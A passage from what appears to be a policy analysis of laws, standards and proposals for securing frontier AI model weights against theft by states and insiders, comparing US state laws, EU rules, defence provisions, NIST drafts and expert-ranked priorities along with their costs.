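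New York's RAISE Act uses much of the same wording. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they secure unreleased weights. They must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the reporting rules at the developers' expense and may add requirements.

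New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

New York also requires privately held developers to list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of the company. RAND counts leverage through investment as one way a state could gain access to a model, so the list could help officials notice a worrying investor, though the Act does not require them to look for one.

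Illinois adopted the same core template in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law, SB 315, requires a framework that covers the cybersecurity of unreleased weights. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

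The main addition in Illinois's law is an annual compliance audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. The audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They could reveal that a company is ignoring its own framework, but if the framework requires little, an auditor may only be able to confirm that the company meets those minimal requirements.

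### The military as a customer

Congress set a more demanding goal in December 2025. Section 1513 of that year's defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that the department acquires. The framework covers weights, source code, training data and details of the algorithms, including know-how that the state laws leave out. It must address insider threats, tampering, theft and compromised suppliers.

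Its strictest requirements are for the most capable AI systems, which are likely to attract the most capable attackers. They must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the computers the US government uses for intelligence and military command. This is probably the closest American law comes to demanding SL4 or SL5. The department must change its procurement rules to make these requirements binding on its contractors. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* expects it to use an existing programme that assesses defence contractors' cybersecurity.

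Section 1513 requires a progress report to Congress by mid-June 2026 but sets no deadline for finishing the framework. It requires the Secretary to weigh better security against slower AI development. The section covers only systems the department has acquired, so it probably excludes a developer's newest internal model. It specifies no penalty, though a contractor that broke the rules would presumably risk losing its contract.

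A companion provision, Section 1512, covers the department's own use of AI. It gave the department 180 days to adopt a policy against threats such as model tampering and extraction, and required it to report to Congress on gaps in its defences by 31 August 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025).

### What a company could leave out

| Rule | What it protects | Against whom | Main outside check | Maximum penalty |
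|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The model and its physical infrastructure | Not specified; the Code adds insiders and non-state attackers | European Commission | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Unreleased weights | Internal or external parties | Attorney General, with help from whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Unreleased weights | Internal or external parties | New state office and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
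| Illinois SB 315 | Unreleased weights | Follows the California template | Independent audit every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US defence act, Section 1513 | AI the Defense Department acquires, including weights and algorithms | The most capable attackers | Procurement rules, once the department writes them | None named |

RAND's SL3 framework contains 262 controls, while SB 53's clause on weights is 17 words long. Length is a crude measure, so it helps to compare the two on particular protections.

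| Protection at SL3 | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| A few central copies of the weights | No limit on copies and no duty to keep track of them |
| No direct read access for staff | A description of how the company guards against insiders, by any method |
| Attempts by elite outside testers to break in | A description of how the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but no duty to test security |
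| Two independent layers of security | Nothing |

Suppose a company's framework says that it encrypts its unreleased weights, logs who opens them, trains its staff and reviews its security every year. RAND lists these measures at SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs. If the company keeps its promises, it appears to satisfy the clause on weights, even if hundreds of employees can copy the model and nobody has tested the defences. It could also weaken the promises later, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

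No court appears to have ruled on a framework this thin. California's Attorney General might argue that a few vague lines do not describe the company's practices, and that argument would be easier to make in New York, where the law includes the words "in detail". The same company would have more trouble in Europe, because "adequate", though vague, applies to the protection itself. The Commission could reasonably find SL1 inadequate for a frontier model.

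SB 53 makes a company's promises legally enforceable, because a company that breaks its own framework violates the law. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since a developer that promises SL3 and falls slightly short risks a penalty, while one that promises SL1 and delivers it does not. Customers and investors may encourage companies to promise more, if they read the frameworks and can tell a strong one from a weak one.

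Legislators had some reason to avoid a checklist of security measures, because attack methods change quickly and RAND's experts disagreed about which measures were needed against state attackers. The EU Code addresses this by requiring companies to name the attackers they intend to stop, while leaving most of the methods open.

### The rule that controlled exports of weights

The US government briefly had a rule that directly covered model weights. The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. It required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and exempted weights that developers had published. It also set security conditions for data centres abroad whose operators wanted to import large numbers of advanced chips under a general authorisation.

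The security conditions mattered more for preventing theft than the licence did, because thieves can bypass licensing. The conditions addressed the risk that a poorly guarded data centre abroad could give a foreign state access to both the chips and any model running on them.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend the many countries placed in its second tier. No single rule appears to have replaced it. The government went back to the older controls on chips, issued guidance on spotting smugglers and has since changed the controls piece by piece. In November 2026, for example, it restricted chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. General export rules may still forbid sending a model to a foreign weapons programme. The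 Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it, would help officials locate chips, but it wouldn't set a standard for protecting model weights.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

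An external auditor could be a real improvement, because no developer appears to have published an outside audit of its weight security. But the reported commitments concern how a company supervises itself, and none appears to set a level of protection for weights. Without such a level, an auditor can judge whether the company's controls work as intended, but not whether they are strong enough. The Accord is therefore best read as a promise by companies to be checked, which they can withdraw without paying a fine.

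### Britain and China

Neither the United Kingdom nor China appears to have a legal duty specific to frontier weights. In January 2025, the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI. Its principles include protecting models and data from unauthorised access, but it does not set security levels like RAND's. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive one.

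In the meantime, British operators can adapt general standards. A US government workshop agenda published by NIST (2026) includes a talk by Tom Green of the University of Bristol on using the National Cyber Security Centre's assessment framework for a leading AI supercomputer.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires organisations to protect their networks according to each network's importance, and this includes AI developers' servers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply mainly to services offered to the public and focus on content, training data and users' privacy. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, so they have fewer secret weights to protect.

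### Standards still in draft

A law can demand "adequate" security or ask companies to follow "national standards" without listing controls, provided that a suitable standard exists. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared the most widely used security standards, including NIST's catalogues and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. Its report, *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), concludes that none was designed for such a data centre, although many of their controls remain useful.

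Existing standards do not sufficiently cover the protection of checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training so that they can resume after a failure. Each copy is portable, and a developer that saved one every hour for 90 days and deleted none would have 2,160 to protect.

Monitoring is another gap. Conventional defences inspect traffic entering or leaving a building, but most traffic in a training cluster passes between chips inside the building, often too fast to inspect. Responding to a suspected intrusion is also expensive. If a company stopped 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, it would lose $4.8 million a day, nearly five times California's maximum penalty for a violation. The think tank also found that standards rarely address electromagnetic leaks outside classified sites, and that the industry has no shared vocabulary for incidents such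 as weight theft.

It recommends using overlays, which adapt a general standard to a particular setting, rather than writing a new one. NIST already plans a series of overlays for five categories of AI use, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). They are based on the same catalogue that RAND adapted for SL3.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST published its first response, Guo and Tomlinson's draft SP 800-239, in July 2026. They agree that AI data centres lack established standards and best practices. They recommend measures including logging customers' queries to detect distillation, checking every request even if it comes from inside the network, and requiring a person to approve critical actions. They add that some high-security sites can limit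 the rate of outgoing data, but they don't suggest a figure.

The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to separate work, so a facility could follow all of it and remain exposed to cargo thieves, saboteurs and employees recruited by attackers. It also overstates the protection from confidential computing, which it describes as ensuring that data stays isolated even from data-centre operators. Researchers had already defeated that isolation in 2025 with cheap devices attached to a server's memory.

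Private companies can ignore the guidance, but voluntary NIST documents often become binding through contracts. According to Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), federal contractors already have to follow NIST's main catalogue of controls, and procurement rules could incorporate the new guidance too. A finished standard would also matter under the state laws. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they approach incorporating national standards, so a company that ignored a NIST standard for AI data centres would find it harder to write a convincing framework.

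NIST heard the more demanding proposals at its workshop on 22 and 23 July 2026, where RAND's Jair Aguirre presented the SL3 standard and Lisa Thiergart presented the SL5 draft. Another speaker from the SL5 project proposed adapting the US rules for secret-intelligence facilities to AI data centres. Tomlinson, who works at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, spoke about a framework for a data-centre security standard. The workshop agenda does not indicate whether NIST will adopt any of these proposals. Public comments on the draft of SP 800-239 closed on 25 September. The draft is meant to prepare for later guidelines on the computing environment, which would form one part of a framework for the whole data centre. It gives no date for the guidelines or the framework.

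## What are governments urged to do, and at what cost?

The main economic argument for government action is that a company bears only part of the harm when someone steals its model, so it spends too little on preventing theft. The developer might not lose a single customer if a foreign intelligence service copied its model and used it quietly. Nevo's 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives the example of a state that plants backdoors in AI systems to exploit in a future war. The developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. IAPS adds that a breach can harm the company's competitors.

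A company that cares only about profit will buy a security measure if

cost of the measure < reduction in the chance of theft × the company's own loss.

The cost of a theft to society includes other people's losses as well as the company's. Suppose a measure costs $300 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the measure saves it an average of $100 million a year, so the company will not buy it. If the theft would also cost other people $9 billion, the measure saves an average of $1 billion a year in total, more than three times its price. The conclusion depends on these figures, which are invented. If other people stood to lose less than $2 billion, the measure would cost society more than it saved.

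It makes sense for governments to fund or require a security measure only if a theft would badly harm people outside the company, the measure makes theft less likely, and companies wouldn't adopt it on their own. The harm to outsiders is smaller if anyone will soon be able to download a similar model. Nevo does not quantify that harm, and nobody can directly observe how much a measure reduces the chance of theft by a state.

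Competition also gives developers a reason to spend too little on security. Nevo argues that a developer that invests heavily in it falls behind American rivals that do not. A rule covering all American developers would remove this disadvantage without public money, but it would not bind developers in other countries. Public money is easier to justify for work that no single company has reason to fund, such as basic research on tamper-resistant chips.

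In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) favours strict rules but also presents the opposing argument that companies already have strong reasons to avoid catastrophes and Chinese dominance, so light regulation and export controls are enough. The reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic, at or just below SL3, weaken this argument but don't refute it, because the higher levels are technically difficult as well as expensive. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

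### What the experts ranked first

For *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, Gekker and colleagues invited 30 people to initial interviews, and five took part. From these interviews they drew up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts added to the list and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven of them came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Another seven experts estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers counted the existing efforts in each area, and the team calculated

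cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

"Effort" means the difficulty of organising and completing a project, not its dollar cost. The formula adds one to the number of existing efforts to count the proposed project.

| Rank | Most important (score) | Most cost-effective (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage (46.9) | Online hub of security tools and training (2.29) |
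| 2 | Sharing of intelligence and incident reports (46.8) | Specifications for top-tier test attacks (1.27) |
| 3 | Permission systems for AI agents (46.0) | Plans for responding to incidents (1.00) |
| 4 | Confidential computing (42.7) | Risk management for AI agents (0.84) |
| 5 | AI that writes safer code (41.0) | Study of AI attacks on their own infrastructure (0.65) |

The online hub's importance score was less than a fifth of deterrence's, but the hub ranks first for cost-effectiveness because it would be easy to build. Methods for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance and had the second-highest raw score for cost-effectiveness (1.74), but the published list of cost-effective projects omits them.

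The order of the five most important projects means little. Before averaging the ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If one of the 14 experts had changed a 4 to a 5, the project's average would have risen by at least 6.4 points, enough to move safer code from fifth place to first. The experts disagreed more about deterrence than about the average project, but largely agreed on confidential computing.

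Some of the authors could profit from the results. Employees of the security-testing company Irregular helped design the interviews and the workshop, and co-wrote the paper. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND's independent review is a useful check on the text, but the reviewers could not change who attended the workshop, and the authors recruited participants partly through their own professional networks.

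The main proposals also have overlapping authors. Nevo is a senior author of the priorities paper, and Asher Brass Gershovich co-wrote both that paper and the IAPS report on data centres. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

### From threats to proposals

Nearly all of the proposals are addressed to the US government.

| Proposal | Threat it addresses | Government action so far |
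|---|---|---|
| Security standard for AI data centres | Weaknesses that no single supplier is responsible for | Partial draft from NIST |
| Research funding and safer supply chains | Side channels, tampered parts and withheld parts | No dedicated programme apparent |
| Sprint to SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Related bills and military procurement rules, but no sprint |
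| Sharing of intelligence and incidents | The same attack working on one developer after another | Voluntary schemes, a public warning and some state reporting laws |
| Government vetting of staff | Spies and employees under pressure | No programme for AI developers apparent |
| Declared policy of deterrence | Theft by states that expect no penalty | General statements, but no published strategy |

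**Standards, research and supply chains.** IAPS's four recommendations include sharing information about incidents and creating a security standard for AI data centres. The standard would start with today's best practice and later become strict enough to protect against state attackers. Governments could then require it in their own contracts and as a condition of chip exports, and companies could use it to reassure insurers and customers.

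IAPS also wants public funding for research on neglected problems such as side channels and the covert removal of weights. It suggests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, hire two programme managers, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains. Finally, it recommends finding out which parts come from China and moving their production to more trusted countries. The Commerce Department could encourage this through import rules and conditions on export licences.

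The US government has acted most on standards. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop cybersecurity standards for advanced AI models, according to Reuters' *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security* (2026). Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order's framework for deploying frontier models securely is voluntary. NIST's partial draft for data centres followed in July.

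Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate a two- to three-year national effort to reach SL5, covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and combined security operations. DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove its properties mathematically. The government would share anti-tampering technology that it has sometimes kept to itself, and might stockpile critical components as it does oil. Every quarter, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with secret software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, because commercial testers cannot imitate a state's methods.

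After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would build small sites that run models but do not train them. Full-scale sites would follow. The government would own these and run them in partnership with companies, as it does its national laboratories.

The timetable for Nevo's sprint looks optimistic. Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need government support. Part of the difference is that the sprint aims to have the tools ready, not to bring every developer to SL5.

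Congress has considered a smaller step. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) would direct the NSA to write a playbook for protecting AI technology from theft. A Senate version by Mark Kelly and Todd Young should also cover insider threats, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. According to AGORA, the House bill had not become law by January 2026 (*Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, 2025), and the Senate bill had not by February (*S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, 2025). Either bill would give developers advice but not pay for secure buildings.

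**Shared intelligence and incident reports.** Intelligence agencies know about state attacks that companies never hear of, and companies may keep attacks on their own systems quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. IAPS therefore wants agencies and companies to share information with each other. It wants near misses reported too, because a failed attack on one developer can warn the others. It suggests using a forthcoming federal rule on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, or else adding a reporting duty to government contracts.

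Competitors in other industries, including banking and energy, exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 ordered one for AI. In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described it as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The agency had already released a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents in January 2025 (CISA, 2025).

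The government shared some intelligence publicly in its September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation, which described the campaigns' methods and the signs developers could use to recognise them. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the advisory also urged model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. This is a sensible response to campaigns that spread their queries over many accounts and providers, since each company sees only part of the activity.

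Companies may hesitate to share information about security incidents because a report could expose them to lawsuits, or because competition authorities might object to rivals exchanging information. A new federal council for sharing threats to critical infrastructure lacks the legal protections that its predecessor gave participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. CNAS (2025) expects voluntary sharing by AI developers to become insufficient as they have more to lose from openness. A legal duty to report incidents would help, but only with those that a company has noticed.

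**Vetting of staff.** An ordinary background check covers criminal records and past jobs. Gekker and colleagues point out that it would miss debts that make someone easy to bribe, or contacts with a foreign intelligence service. They cite North Korean agents who got American technology jobs with stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets to benefit China.

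The government could extend its security clearances to people in sensitive jobs at AI companies, or offer a narrower check, such as one for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. Nevo notes that employment law might need exceptions, for which the rules on nuclear plants are a precedent. The 2025 military procurement framework covers insider threats only for AI that the Defense Department acquires.

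To deter the theft of model weights and attacks on data centres, Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed secret policy for officials and a shorter public statement of the consequences, such as sanctions. They say no government office is currently responsible for this work.

A penalty will not deter a thief who expects to go undetected. If a state values stolen weights at $490 million, the estimated cost of training Grok 4, and sees a 20 per cent chance of being exposed, the penalty must exceed about $2.5 billion to outweigh the gain. Gekker and colleagues believe that the United States usually identifies who carried out a major attack but finds it harder to prove this in public. They also warn that calling AI companies strategic assets could draw attention to their value and their weakness.

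In October 2024 a presidential memorandum made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign spies. The order of June 2026 repeated the aim of protecting American intellectual property from adversaries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Neither declared a penalty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer when he said sanctions were "on the table", but he was talking about covert distillation, not stolen weights.

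### The price in time and money

Brianna Rosen, who judged that both leading developers fall short of SL3, says they would need to isolate their systems, restrict employees' access and control their suppliers more tightly. The Free Press Journal reports that these steps could slow model development. If the purpose of security is to preserve a lead over China, too much delay would defeat that purpose.

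Suppose a developer leads by seven months and there is a 50 per cent chance that a theft wipes out the lead. Its expected lead is 3.5 months. If stricter security delays the developer by two months, its lead falls to five months, so its expected lead grows only if the measures cut the chance of theft below 30 per cent. If the chance of theft had been only 10 per cent without the measures, the expected lead would have been 6.3 months, and even perfect security would not have made up for the delay. Preventing misuse of a stolen model could still justify the measures.

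Nevo replies that a government can develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether anyone should use them, so preparation does not slow AI progress. This argument is convincing for research, feasibility studies and prototypes, but less so for staff vetting and secure buildings, which developers have to begin years before they need them. Waiting also carries risks. Edouard Harris, co-author of the Gladstone AI report, told TIME's *Exclusive Report* that dozens of new data centres could become "stranded assets" because their owners cannot upgrade them to the required level of security.

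The only large cost estimate for these proposals is Nevo's "tens of billions" of dollars for full-scale SL5 sites. An ordinary one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion, so much of Nevo's estimate may be for chips, power and buildings that developers would want anyway. Nevo does not say how much of it is the extra cost of security, which a government needs to know to decide on a subsidy.

IAPS's summary of its recommendations contains no budget. Gekker and colleagues scored the effort involved in vetting, information sharing and deterrence but did not estimate their cost in dollars. They suggest that the government share the cost of measures that mainly protect national security, through direct funding, tax relief or promises to buy from secure developers. Taxpayers would be subsidising some very rich companies, and the government would have to check that it was not paying for work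 the companies had already planned.

### Foreign staff, secrecy and power

Clearance investigations examine foreign travel and contacts, and immigrants usually have more of both. Spies are also rare, so even good screening mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and the screening catches 80 per cent of spies but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 100 innocent people and, on average, fewer than two spies. If foreign contacts count heavily, many of those innocent people will be foreign-born.

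A dispute in June 2026 showed how crude a rule based on nationality can be. The Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. The article argues that this wasted time defenders could have spent using the models to repair software. The ban applied to customers, so it is only indirect evidence of how the government would treat employees.

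Gekker and colleagues reply that vetting should consider the whole person and be strictest only for those with the most sensitive access. They accept that excessive checks would slow research and drive away talented people. They propose no specific safeguard against bias, though a right of appeal and published rejection rates by nationality would help reveal it.

Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. Arnold would treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Outside researchers could then no longer examine them freely, and an employee who revealed a safety problem might face prosecution. Arnold has written at length about the harm that government secrecy does, but argues that publishing more information cannot stop espionage. Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated and require safety tests and disclosure for middle-tier models,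 keeping only their weights and other sensitive parts secret.

Independent evaluators could preserve some scrutiny of secret models. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, supports giving such evaluators access to companies' internal systems to assess the models and their safeguards. But evaluators who needed security clearances would depend on the government for access and might not be free to publish what they found.

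Strict rules could also concentrate power. Only a few companies could afford SL5, and developers would need approval from the agencies running a government-owned site to use it. Those agencies might also decide who could work there and who could inspect it. Gekker and colleagues suggest independent audits, possibly through a joint board of government and industry, to stop either side from dominating. The board would do little to protect smaller developers or the public unless they had seats too.

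### Could any of this keep out a state?

Government help is less likely to make AI developers safe if governments cannot protect their own secrets. IAPS concedes that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", a second-hand claim that he attributed to the head of the NSA. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) reports that an official told the Associated Press more cautiously that the model had identified weaknesses in secure systems during a test, which does not mean that anyone exploited them.

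IAPS replies that model weights are unusually easy to defend in one respect, because a spy cannot memorise terabytes of numbers or describe them over the telephone, as they could with a secret document. This argument does not apply to algorithmic insights, which a person can memorise or describe.

Security can also be worth paying for even if it sometimes fails. To breach a developer that had reached SL4, a state would have to use one of the few OC5 operations it can run each year, and might have to give up another target. That would be a substantial gain even if SL5 turned out to be impossible. Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL4 in two to three years with their own money.
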